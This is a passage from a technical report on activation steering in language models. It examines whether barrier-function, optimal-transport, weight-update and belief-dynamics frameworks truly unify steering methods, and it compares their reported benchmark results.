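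Grouping methods into these three families is less reliable as a basis for claims about principles, because methods in the same family can have very different objectives. Zhao and colleagues' barrier-function account leaves out unsupervised feature learning. This could be because the account needs labelled examples, which neither SAEs nor deep causal transcoding use in training. Or the account might be unable to accommodate reconstruction, which would be an obstacle to including SAEs but not deep causal transcoding.

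## Can one function describe both input reading and output optimisation?

Zhao and colleagues argue that both families push an activation in a direction that raises the value of some function h, and that they differ only in where h comes from. They build a steering method on this idea and call it ODESteer, after ordinary differential equations (ODEs), which describe how something changes from moment to moment.

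### Addition as one step along a path

They write steering as

a + T·v(a)

where T is the strength and the vector v may depend on the activation a. Now suppose the activation moves gradually instead, with v as its velocity at each point:

da/dt = v(a)

The "time" t measures how much steering the activation has received so far, not clock time or position in the text. The simplest way to follow such a path numerically is Euler's method, which multiplies the current velocity by a length of time and adds the result to the current position. One Euler step of length T gives a + T·v(a), so ordinary steering is a single large step along the path.

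The size of the step matters only if the velocity changes along the path. Suppose an activation is a single number a, which starts at 1 and has velocity −a. After one unit of time, the true path is at 0.37. A single Euler step lands on 0, while ten small steps reach 0.35. If the velocity is the same everywhere, the path is a straight line and one step lands exactly on it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about CAA. For CAA and other fixed vectors, the differential equation is therefore a new description of the same computation. RE-Control was already following such an equation in small steps, recomputing the gradient of its value function before each one.

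### Choosing a direction by choosing h

The path also has to lead somewhere useful. Zhao and colleagues take the barrier function from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines such as cars and robots in acceptable states. The function h is positive in the desired region of activation space and negative outside it. A push raises h when

∇h(a)·v(a) > 0

and the steepest way to raise it is to push along the gradient ∇h itself.

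For input reading, they choose the log-density ratio:

h(a) = log p₊(a) − log p₋(a)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probability densities of activations on positive and negative texts. This h is positive wherever an activation is likelier under the positive examples.

Suppose both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, which means that every number in the activation varies independently with a variance of 1. Then log p₊(a) is −½‖a − μ₊‖² plus a constant, log p₋(a) has the same form, and

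∇h(a) = −(a − μ₊) + (a − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋

The activation cancels, leaving the difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the positive average is (2, 1) and the negative average is (0, 0), this h is 2a₁ + a₂ − 2.5. It equals +2.5 at the positive average and −2.5 at the negative one.

A logistic-regression probe estimates the log-density ratio without assuming Gaussian classes. If p is the probe's probability that a is positive, and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of training examples, then

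h(a) = log[p / (1 − p)] + log(N₋/N₊) = θ·a + log(N₋/N₊)

and the gradient is θ, the probe's weights.

For output optimisation, Zhao and colleagues start from a function s(a) that scores an activation, and subtract a threshold ε:

h(a) = s(a) − ε

The threshold marks where the desired region begins but does not affect the gradient. An example is RE-Control, where s is the trained value function.

These derivations are correct, but they cover less of input reading than the word "unified" suggests. In the original two-dimensional example, the variances were 4 and 0.25, not 1 and 1, and the gradient of the log-density ratio was the ideal probe's direction, (0.5, 4). The difference in means, (2, 1), still raises h because its dot product with the gradient is 5, but the principal component, (1, 0), also raises h, with a dot product of 0.5. A small push in any direction less than 90 degrees from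 the gradient raises h, and a random direction has an even chance of doing so.

Zhao and colleagues say that PCA and covariance-based methods are also meant to find directions likely to raise this h, but they give no derivation. MiMiC can lower it. Suppose each activation is a single number, with mean 0 and variance 4 in the negative class and mean 2 and variance 1 in the positive class. MiMiC moves a to a/2 + 2, so an activation at 3 goes to 3.5. The log-density ratio peaks at about 2.67 and falls beyond that, so this move lowers the ratio slightly. MiMiC is designed to match one distribution to another, not to raise the ratio at every point.

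### Every fixed vector has a barrier function

The MiMiC example and the objections from here to the experiments are this report's own reasoning, apart from the results credited to named works.

For any vector v, the function h(a) = v·a has gradient v, so adding v raises h at every activation. This is true of the vectors from CAA and BiPO, but also of the control in Yang and colleagues' evaluation suite that shuffles the training examples before subtracting the averages. The existence of a barrier function is therefore not evidence that a method does anything sensible.

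Methods whose push varies with the activation aren't much more constrained. Prompt Steering Replacement reads the activation a along a direction w and adds λ(a)z to it. Unless w and z are parallel, this push isn't the gradient of any function, but it still never lowers h(a) = z·a.

So the substance of the framework is its choice of h for each family. For input reading, h is a log-density ratio calculated from the activations that texts produce, and for output optimisation, it is a score for what the model does. These are not necessarily the same function, so the interesting question is when they are.

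### When a log-density ratio is also a score

Bayes' rule gives an answer. Write π₊ and π₋ for the proportions of positive and negative examples in the data. Then

log[P(+|a) / P(−|a)] = log[p₊(a) / p₋(a)] + log(π₊/π₋)

The left-hand side is the log-odds that an example with activation a has a positive label. The last term doesn't depend on a.

Suppose a label of + means that the model went on to show the behaviour, for example by complying with a request. Suppose also that the recorded activation determines how likely that is. Then the left-hand side is the log-odds of the model's output, which is a natural score for output optimisation to maximise. The two versions of h differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. If the data are balanced and the model complied in 80% of cases with a certain activation, both versions equal log 4, or about 1.39.

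Under these conditions the two families are estimating the same function by different routes. The conditions are demanding, though.

If the labels describe the text and not the model's behaviour, one function can change while the other stays constant. For example, a model might recognise popular misconceptions but repeat them anyway. Suppose 80% of the texts that produce activation A are true, compared with 20% for activation B, and the model's next answer is true 40% of the time at both. Moving from B to A raises the log-density ratio from −1.39 to 1.39, while the log-odds of a true answer stay at −0.41.

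ODESteer's training data have labels of this kind. For truthfulness, Zhao and colleagues append supplied true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions and record the activation at the last token. For helpfulness, they append preferred and rejected answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, and for toxicity, they use toxic and harmless comments from a public dataset. None of these labels records what the steered model would have done. A researcher could get closer to the Bayes condition by sorting prompts by the model's own answers, as some input-reading methods do.

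The other condition is that the recorded activation determines the behaviour. One activation at one token usually doesn't, because attention heads in later layers also take information from earlier tokens. Suppose an earlier token determines whether the model will refuse, and the recorded activation contains a copy of that information which no later layer uses. The copy predicts refusal, so the log-density ratio changes along the copy's direction, but editing the copy doesn't change the answer.

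RE-Control can agree with input reading even when this condition fails, because its training never measures the effect of a push. If the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, the ideal value function is P(+|a). A perfect probe trained on the same outcomes would estimate the same quantity, and both would pick up any misleading copies. Zhao and colleagues' unification works best in this case, and RE-Control is also the output-optimisation method that most resembles a probe. BiPO and LoReFT measure the effect of a push directly, so they agree with the log-density ratio only if the activation determines the behaviour.

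Even then, the agreement covers only the activations that ordinary text produces, and output optimisation can push beyond them.

### One vector for many prompts

RE-Control calculates a new push for each activation, so the push always points in a direction that increases RE-Control's own score. Methods such as BiPO and RePS train one vector for all prompts by minimising an average loss, which can improve even if the loss on some prompts gets worse. Suppose that, for each unit of push along some direction, the score rises by 3 on two prompts and falls by 1 on a third. The average rises by 1.67, so training favours the push even though it lowers the score on the third prompt. If h is the score minus a threshold, the push also lowers h on that prompt. The function h(a) = v·a would still rise, but this is true for any vector v.

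It's also unclear what s(a) would be for these methods. BiPO's loss depends on the probability of a whole answer to a particular question, with the vector added at every position, so the same activation could have different scores in two different conversations. A barrier function h for BiPO would need to take every activation in the conversation as input. Otherwise, each prompt would have its own h, and the trained vector would be a compromise between them.

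### Rising without arriving

Zhao and colleagues also use barrier functions to claim that if a push strictly raises h at every activation, the activation is guaranteed to eventually enter the desired region and stay there. They describe this as a simplified form of a result from control theory. However, the simplified condition only guarantees that an activation already in the region will stay there, not that one outside will enter.

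The original condition, as set out by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, is

dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0, such as κ(h) = h. Inside the desired region, h is positive and the condition allows it to fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0. Outside the region, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h has to climb at no less than a certain rate. That minimum rate is what brings the system back. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, explain that outside the region −h acts as a measure of how far there is left to go, and the condition forces it to shrink. Their proof also assumes either that the motion continues for all time or that the region is closed and bounded.

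Without a minimum rate, h can keep rising and never reach 0. Take an activation with two numbers, x and s, and let h = x. Let the velocities be

dx/dt = exp(−s) and ds/dt = 1

starting from x = −2 and s = 0. The rate exp(−s) is positive everywhere, so h strictly increases at every activation, as the simplified condition requires. The solution is

x = −1 − exp(−t)

which is −1.37 at time 1 and −1.007 at time 5. It never passes −1, and the desired region begins at 0. The original condition excludes this case, because close to x = −1 it demands a climb of at least −κ(−1), a fixed positive amount, while the actual rate shrinks towards zero.

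On their project page, Zhao and colleagues state only the weaker claim, that activations stay in the desired region.

None of this affects a linear h. In the identity-covariance example, adding the difference in means raises h by 5 per unit of strength, so half a unit raises h at the negative average from −2.5 to 0, the boundary. ODESteer uses a nonlinear h and moves along its gradient scaled to length 1, so h rises at a rate of ‖∇h(a)‖, which can become small.

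The guarantee has a further problem when applied to ODESteer. The method rescales each activation to length 1 before calculating h, so h depends only on the activation's direction. The possible directions form a sphere, and any smooth function on a sphere has a highest point, where its gradient is zero. So this h can't strictly increase at every activation. Zhao and colleagues prove only that it increases "almost everywhere", which doesn't prevent a path from stalling at a local peak where h is still negative. Their check of 100 negative activations from TruthfulQA supports the method better than the proposition does, because h rose consistently along every path.

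Control theorists normally know what counts as safe, such as keeping a minimum distance from the car in front. Here the researcher estimates the safe region from examples. *Barrier Steering* (2026), by Tran, Verma and colleagues, keeps the original condition and, when an activation falls outside the learned region, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. Its "time" runs from one token to the next, unlike ODESteer's. The researchers state that their guarantees depend on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property. A linear h can fail to do so because it keeps rising as the push grows, even at strengths where the model writes nonsense.

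### What the nonlinear function adds

ODESteer fits a logistic regression to 8,000 random features that approximate products of pairs of numbers in the activation. The resulting h is roughly quadratic, so the steering direction depends on the current activation.

A quadratic h can capture differences that a fixed vector can't. Suppose activations have one number, both classes average 0, and the variance is 4 for the positive class and 1 for the negative class. The difference in means is zero, and a linear probe has nothing to find. The log-density ratio is

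h(a) = 3a²/8 − 0.69

with a gradient of 0.75a. Following it moves a positive activation up and a negative one down, towards the outer areas where positive examples are more common.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the general form for a closely related method that uses a degree-two polynomial. Leaving out a constant factor, the push is

(M₊ − M₋)a + c(μ₊ − μ₋)

where M₊ and M₋ are the classes' second moments (the average of each activation multiplied by its own transpose) and c is a setting of the method. The push is a multiple of the ordinary difference in means plus a correction that varies with the activation.

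Zhao and colleagues tested ODESteer on truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity. For truthfulness they measured the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. They also tested a version that uses the same h but takes only one step, and they treated ITI as the version with a linear h. Dalili and colleagues later built on ODESteer's code to compare several of the same methods, trying a range of strengths for each and reporting the best. These are the scores for LLaMA3.1-8B:

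| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Dalili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| RE-Control | 47.0 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 51.7 | 61.0 |
| ITI (linear h) | 54.4 | 53.6 |
| ODESteer, one step | 62.1 | not tested |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 63.2 | 62.5 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, ODESteer beats ITI by 8.8 points, and the one-step version already has 7.7 of them. The other nine steps add 1.1, which isn't much more than the variation between runs. On Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B the nonlinear h likewise accounts for more than 80% of the gain over ITI. Replacing Euler's method with a more accurate solver raised the LLaMA score only from 63.2 to 63.3. So most of the improvement comes from the choice of h, and following the differential equation closely makes little difference. (The extra steps are cheap, however. ODESteer generated about 107 tokens per second,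 compared with 115 without steering.)

Zhao and colleagues applied every method to the residual stream at one middle layer, whereas ITI normally changes selected attention heads and RE-Control normally changes the last layer. The comparison therefore doesn't quite test either method as originally described, and RE-Control's low score is weak evidence about output optimisation in general.

Dalili and colleagues' results also change how to interpret the gain. Zhao and colleagues report tuning the strength for ITI and for the PCA method, but not for difference in means. When its strength was tuned in Dalili and colleagues' tests, difference in means scored 61.0 on LLaMA, 1.5 points below ODESteer, and both scores varied by 2 points or more between runs. ODESteer led by 2.0 points on Mistral-7B and 1.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Falcon-7B, ODESteer scored 32.1, well below both the 37.9 for difference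 in means and the 42.2 that Zhao and colleagues had reported for ODESteer. Dalili and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to favour one of these baselines over another. The nonlinear h clearly improves on a linear probe in most of these tests, but its advantage over a well-tuned difference in means is small and unreliable.

If steering works by raising the log-density ratio, a probe should be a better guide than difference in means. Difference in means gives the gradient of that ratio only if the covariance is a multiple of the identity, while a probe makes no such assumption. But difference in means beat ITI on all four models in Dalili and colleagues' tests, and Li and colleagues had found the same when they invented ITI. This may be because a linear probe estimates the ratio badly in thousands of dimensions, and ODESteer may do better because its estimate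 is better. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how accurately each method estimates the ratio with how well it steers.

The estimate is also least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. Dalili and colleagues fitted ODESteer to TruthfulQA and then tested the steered LLaMA model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 20.4% with ODESteer and to 15.8% with difference in means. The fitted h has a gradient on arithmetic prompts too, and ODESteer follows it even though the training data contained no arithmetic. When the researchers weakened the steering on prompts far from the training activations, GSM8K accuracy recovered to 49.5%, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 4.3 points. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ODESteer lowered accuracy by only about one point, both in this study and in Zhao and colleagues' own test.

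### Trying to add sparse autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues say the main limitation of their framework is that it doesn't include unsupervised feature learning. They call building a barrier function on top of an SAE "nontrivial" and leave it for future work.

The obvious attempt, which again is this report's own, is to use the value of the chosen feature minus a threshold t:

h(a) = max(0, eᵢ·a + bᵢ) − t

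The gradient of h is the encoder row eᵢ where the feature is active and zero where it is inactive, so an inactive feature gives no direction to follow. Most features are inactive on any one token, and developers often want to switch on a feature that is absent. Removing the maximum solves this problem, because eᵢ·a + bᵢ − t has the gradient eᵢ everywhere.

But researchers steer with the decoder column dᵢ, not the encoder row. In the earlier example with two overlapping features, adding the column raises h, but so does adding any other vector less than 90 degrees from the row. The column was preferable because it leaves the other feature unchanged, and a function that measures only one feature can't account for that.

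A more promising attempt uses the SAE to label activations as positive if feature i is active and negative if it isn't. If the features are active independently of one another and the reconstruction errors don't depend on feature i, everything else averages out and the difference in means is a multiple of the decoder column dᵢ. With identity covariance, the column is then the gradient of a log-density ratio, as CAA's vector is. Real features only roughly satisfy these assumptions, because related ones tend to be active together. With a more realistic covariance, the gradient also points in a different direction from the column, as the ideal probe did from the difference in means.

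This describes how a developer uses a feature after choosing it, not how the SAE learned it. A barrier function needs a desired region, and the reconstruction loss doesn't favour any region over another. Deep causal transcoding has no desired region during training either, although it measures effects on later layers and involves no reconstruction. In both cases, someone specifies the desired region only when picking a direction from the learned set.

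## What do the other unifying frameworks unify?

The barrier-function account describes steering in terms of the quantity it increases. Other researchers describe it in terms of the map from old activations to new ones, the weight change that would have the same effect, or how the model's output responds. Some of these descriptions apply to an SAE feature as easily as to any other vector, so they cover unsupervised feature learning, which Zhao and colleagues leave out.

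### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving everything as little as possible. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, apply it to steering. To make a model less toxic, they look for a map that moves activations from toxic texts so that they end up distributed like activations from harmless ones. They treat each number in the activation separately and allow only linear maps:

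T(a) = ωa + β

To fit ω and β, they sort the values from each set of texts, pair them by rank, and minimise the squared distance between each harmless value and the mapped toxic one. Suppose the toxic values are 0, 4 and 8 and the harmless ones are 5, 6 and 7. The best map has ω = 0.25 and β = 5, which sends the toxic values exactly to 5, 6 and 7. The difference in means would add 2 to each toxic value, giving 2, 6 and 10, which have the same average as the harmless values but four times the spread.

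The steering function is then (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full transport).

Rodríguez and colleagues write eight earlier methods, including CAA and ITI, as linear maps. None of the eight optimises outputs or uses an SAE. The methods share an operation, but only some of them share an objective. Difference in means is the optimal transport map between two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and MiMiC's formula is the optimal map when the covariances differ. The new method, Linear-AcT, falls between the two because it adjusts the spread of each activation value but, as *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) points out, can't rotate. These three methods solve the same problem under different assumptions about the shape of the data. ITI's probe doesn't solve that problem, and it fits the linear form only because its weights can be used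 as β, as any vector could.

The experiments suggest that adjusting the spread matters little for language models. These are toxicity rates, and accuracies on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer:

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.2% | 5.8% | 21.1% | 25.5% |
| ITI with a probe | 0.7% | 1.6% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
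| Difference in means, as transport | 0.5% | 1.4% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Linear-AcT | 0.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 33.2% |

Only the transport view predicts that full transport should be the right strength. When researchers steered Gemma to write about seven concepts, Linear-AcT worked best at a λ of about 1, while difference in means needed about 2.5 and ITI about 5 for a similar result.

Later work lets different regions of activation space move differently. CHaRS, the method from *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, sorts toxic and harmless activations into clusters, and a transport plan decides how much of each toxic cluster goes to each harmless one. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves that for every possible plan

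Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = μ₊ − μ₋

where pᵢ is the share of toxic activations in cluster i, Dᵢ is that cluster's displacement, and the harmless class is the positive one. The plan can only divide the difference in means among the clusters. Under the original CHaRS protocol, the result was statistically equivalent to adding the difference in means at every layer, in all eight of Makarov's tests on two small models. A variant that moves each token mainly with its nearest clusters did better. With strong steering it left 37–39% less toxicity than difference in means in Gemma and 51–61% less in Granite, an IBM model. But a nearly constant push built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from treating tokens differently.

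The transport objective matches one set of activations to another, so it suits input reading. LinEAS accounts for effects on later layers, but it still needs both sets. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the LinEAS loss as a sum of transport distances over all activation coordinates and layers. Clamping an active SAE feature is also a linear map, since it replaces a with a + (t − eᵢ·a − bᵢ)dᵢ. But the feature wasn't found by solving a transport problem, so clamping again shares only the operation with transport methods.

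### A push as a change of weights

A linear layer turns its input h into Wh + b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write every intervention they study as a change to this layer:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning the layer changes both W and b. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, changes W by the product of two thin matrices. A steering vector changes only b, so Δb is v and m₂ is its strength.

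These interventions differ mainly in whether the change they make depends on the input. In the simplest LoRA, ΔW is a column B times a row A, so for a layer input h, the output changes by B times the number Ah. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement has nearly the same form.

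This framework covers all three families, because an SAE's decoder column can serve as Δb. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) extends the result to a method that adjusts many SAE features at once. If the later computation is roughly linear near the current activation, this adjustment is equivalent to a restricted LoRA update of the weights that follow. But a random vector can also serve as Δb, so the framework unifies only the operation.

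Xu and colleagues' measurements are more informative. For each question they take two prepared answers, A⁺ with the concept and A⁻ with its opposite, and compute

preference log-odds = log[P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)]

utility log-odds = log[(P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻))]

Preference measures which way the model leans, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still do the task. Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 3% and 1%. Preference is log 3, or 1.10, and utility is −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference doubles to 2.20 while utility falls to −4.60. (This definition counts a good answer in other words as a failure, so it is only a rough measure of coherence.)

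The experiments used Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14, with questions about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. The interventions were LoRA, steering vectors and fine-tuning of one layer's weights. The steering vectors came from difference in means, likelihood training and RePS, and none came from an SAE.

Preference followed a three-stage curve for all of them. It changed roughly in proportion to the strength m at first, then the trend bent, and finally it levelled off. Utility peaked near m = 0 and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain both curves by supposing that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that the later layers work less reliably the further a push moves an activation from it. They model the reliability by a factor D(m), which falls as the activation leaves the surface:

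preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + c

utility log-odds = β′D(m) + c′

These formulas fitted the measurements closely, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference formula has up to nine adjustable numbers, because D(m) has separate settings for positive and negative strengths. A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of questions and predict another. On new questions, the average R² for preference ranged from 0.53 to 0.88 for vectors and from −3.79 to 0.27 for fine-tuned weights. A negative R² means the curve predicted worse than a flat line at the average.

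Even among vectors, a shared curve says little about how well each one steers. These are the results for Gemma:

| Vector | Fit of the preference curve (R²) | Psychopathy questions answered as intended | AxBench concept score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 0.48 |
| Difference in means | 0.98 | 53% | 1.16 |
| Trained on likelihood | 0.96 | 97% | 1.70 |
| Trained with RePS | 0.97 | 98% | 1.70 |

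The curve fits the difference-in-means vector as well as it fits the trained vectors, but the difference-in-means vector barely changed the answers to the psychopathy questions.

### When can a push replace fine-tuning?

Changing b is an exact substitute for a fixed push. Whether a push can substitute for a change to W is a harder question, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse for small changes. The feed-forward block in most current models computes

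W_d k, where k = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by

W_d Δk + (ΔW_d)k

A push on the block's input h can change k, but it can't produce the second term, and a single vector usually can't reproduce the effect of the changes to W_g and W_u exactly. A push on the block's output can supply both terms. Adila and colleagues push after the block has added its output to the residual stream, because the feed-forward output makes up only 40–70% of the stream's size there. A push at that point can also cover changes that fine-tuning made to attention.

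In principle, adding the difference between the fine-tuned and the original activation reproduces any fine-tuning at that layer, but a simple function of the activation can't always supply that difference. For example, a block might receive a number x and return x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, while the task requires 2x + F(x). Fine-tuning can rescale F(x) but not the x added to it, and steering by rescaling the output multiplies both by the same factor. Neither method alone works for every x, but combining them does, by halving F(x) and then doubling the sum.

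Adila and colleagues compared trained activation edits with full fine-tuning on six reasoning benchmarks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Edits that vary with the activation, much like LoReFT's but applied at every layer, came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. Fixed vectors, one per layer, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short on average, and 11.8 points short for Qwen 3 4B on a task with long nested lists. So the equivalence held better for edits that vary with the activation than for the fixed vectors that most steering methods produce.

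Fixed vectors did better in image and video generators. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* reports that in Wan2.1, a video model, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, while a low-rank copy of the weight change recovered 69.7%. The vectors' direction mattered, since the fitted vectors raised an image-quality score by 1.4 points and random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7.

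The analysis applies to any small edit, but the experiments cover only edits trained on outputs, so they don't connect the three families. The equivalence does offer another source of vectors. *First-Order Steering* (2026) takes a LoRA trained for some behaviour, calculates how a small amount of it would change the activation on each of many texts, and averages these changes to get the steering vector. For a small change, this average is the difference in mean activation between the adapted model and the original on the same texts. The LoRA is trained by scoring outputs, but the vector is then computed with the same subtraction as in CAA.

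### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare steering with putting examples in the prompt. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that a concept applies, such as that it is playing a psychopath. Bayes' rule says how such a belief should change:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

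Examples in the prompt are evidence, so they change the last term. Earlier work had found that each additional example counts for less, and the researchers model this by letting N examples contribute γN^(1−α), where α (not the strength here) is a fitted number. For steering, they assume the linear representation hypothesis and a logistic classifier that detects the concept along its direction. Adding m times that direction then raises the classifier's log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, which they interpret as a change in the prior. The whole model is

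log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering and b represents the belief without steering or examples.

The equation implies three things. With the strength fixed, the probability of the behaviour should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows. With the examples fixed, it should follow an S-shaped curve as m grows. And the two effects should add up in log-odds, which gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

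N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, if b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at a steering strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Mild steering can make a previously harmless prompt enough to change the model's persona.

Bigelow and colleagues showed models up to 128 examples of answers in character, then asked whether they would say various things. They used five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist, and steered with CAA vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the correlation for the switching points was 0.97. This was harder to achieve than Xu and colleagues' curve-fitting, because the equation has only four adjustable numbers. The equation held for strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas and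 between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, and failed outside those ranges. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

The data support adding am and γN^(1−α) better than they support interpreting am as a change in the prior. The same equation would fit equally well if steering counted as extra evidence and the prior stayed fixed. The reason to treat steering as a change in the prior is that the shift shouldn't depend on the prompt, but Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, which can hide prompts that respond differently.

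All these tests measure outputs. They show that the effects of prompts and vectors add together, which could happen even if the two worked through different heads and neurons. The equation could be applied to a vector from any family, but the researchers tested only CAA and left SAE vectors for future work.

### Response laws and the choice of vector

The similar response curves might seem to be evidence that difference in means and trained vectors have something deeper in common. But any vector would produce much of the same pattern. The log-odds of two answers change smoothly with the activation, so a small push changes them by about

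m(g·v)

where g is the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the activation. This gives every vector a linear region, even a random one, though its slope may be close to zero. Very large pushes also have a predictable effect, because layer normalisation rescales the activation before the final matrix. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows, the logits approach values that depend on the direction of v but no longer on the prompt. Once the logits stop changing, so do preference and utility, and the curves level off.

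A good vector differs from a random one mainly in its slope g·v and in how far that slope holds before the text becomes incoherent. The response laws take the slope as given. Bigelow and colleagues estimate a, and Xu and colleagues estimate α, by measuring behaviour after the vector has been chosen. The transport view does specify a vector, but it needs labelled activations and so covers only input reading. The frameworks that cover every family can do so because they don't specify how to find v.

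Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT. Its loss protects utility by keeping both prepared answers likely, and adds a penalty whenever the preference log-odds fall below a chosen margin. With vectors in Gemma, SPLIT raised the AxBench concept score from 1.70 to 1.85. This shows that a response law can help researchers design a better objective, but the objective is still ordinary output optimisation.

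There is a good case for response laws even if they don't explain where vectors come from, partly because they allow fairer comparisons. Comparing how much preference each vector gains for the same loss of utility avoids the problem of unequal vector lengths, which may have put the probe at a disadvantage in Im and Li's experiments. The basis of comparison can change which method looks better. At equal strength, Makarov's clustered variant produced less fluent text than difference in means, but it was slightly more fluent when Makarov increased the strength of difference in means until the two removed equal amounts of toxicity.

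Another benefit is predicting side effects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, a small push of strength α raises the average prediction loss on the training text by about

½α² × (average variance of M(z))

where M(z) again measures how much more likely token z is after contexts with the concept, and the variance is over the model's own next-token probabilities. There is no term proportional to α, because a fully trained model already minimises this loss. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly doubles the change in log-odds but quadruples the damage. On a million tokens of web text, the loss had the predicted U shape around zero in all the models they tested. Their proof is for difference in means, but a fully trained model is at a minimum whichever way the push goes, so the same reasoning should apply to SAE features.

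A developer using these laws still has to make measurements. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the curve for one context at a time and never compare contexts. A strength that works in a chat could be too weak or too strong when the same model acts as an agent.

SAE features also differ widely in the steering strength they need. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict this strength from the SAE's weights alone, by measuring how closely other decoder columns surround a feature's own. The rank correlation was at most 0.55 in magnitude. In Qwen3-8B, the measure helped predict whether a feature would steer at all, but not which of the working features would need the most strength.

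## Is the direction that reveals a concept the one that changes it?

A read direction is the one that best predicts a concept from an activation. A steer direction is the one along which pushing the activation best changes the model's behaviour. Developers who steer with a probe's weights assume the two directions are the same, or close enough. Li and colleagues' truthfulness probe casts doubt on this assumption, since its weights classified well but steered badly. This section starts with the last layer, where the theory is clearest.

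### Two directions for one concept

Let a be the activation at the last layer and u(y) the row of the final matrix that belongs to token y. The logit of y is a·u(y), which gives

log[P(queen) / P(king)] = a·(u(queen) − u(king))

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king and queen or man and woman for gender. If the model represents gender linearly, the differences between unembedding vectors, u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man), point in the same direction, r. The dot product a·r of the activation a with r then gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a scale that depends on the pair, so r is a read direction.

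Adding r to the activation makes the female word more likely, but it may also change other things. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language do across "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A clean steer direction s for gender has a positive dot product with gender's read direction and a dot product of zero with the read direction of every separable concept.

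The earlier example of two overlapping SAE features works the same way. The read directions are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for French. Adding (1, 0) also raises the log-odds of the French word, while adding (1, −0.75) leaves them unchanged.

To get from r to s, Park, Choe and Veitch need a way to measure angles between read directions, and the ordinary one won't do. Training determines only the dot products a·u(y). Stretching every word vector along one axis and shrinking every activation to match would leave all the predictions alone and still change the angle between two read directions. They therefore choose an inner product under which separable concepts are perpendicular:

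⟨r, r′⟩ = r·C⁻¹r′

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This causal inner product rests on the assumption that learning whether a randomly chosen word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it is male or female. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that it turns each read direction into the matching steer direction:

s = C⁻¹r

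In the example, word vectors with variances of 1.36 and 0.64 and a covariance of 0.48 would turn (1, 0) into (1, −0.75). (The assumption leaves a whole family of inner products open, and this is the simplest member.)

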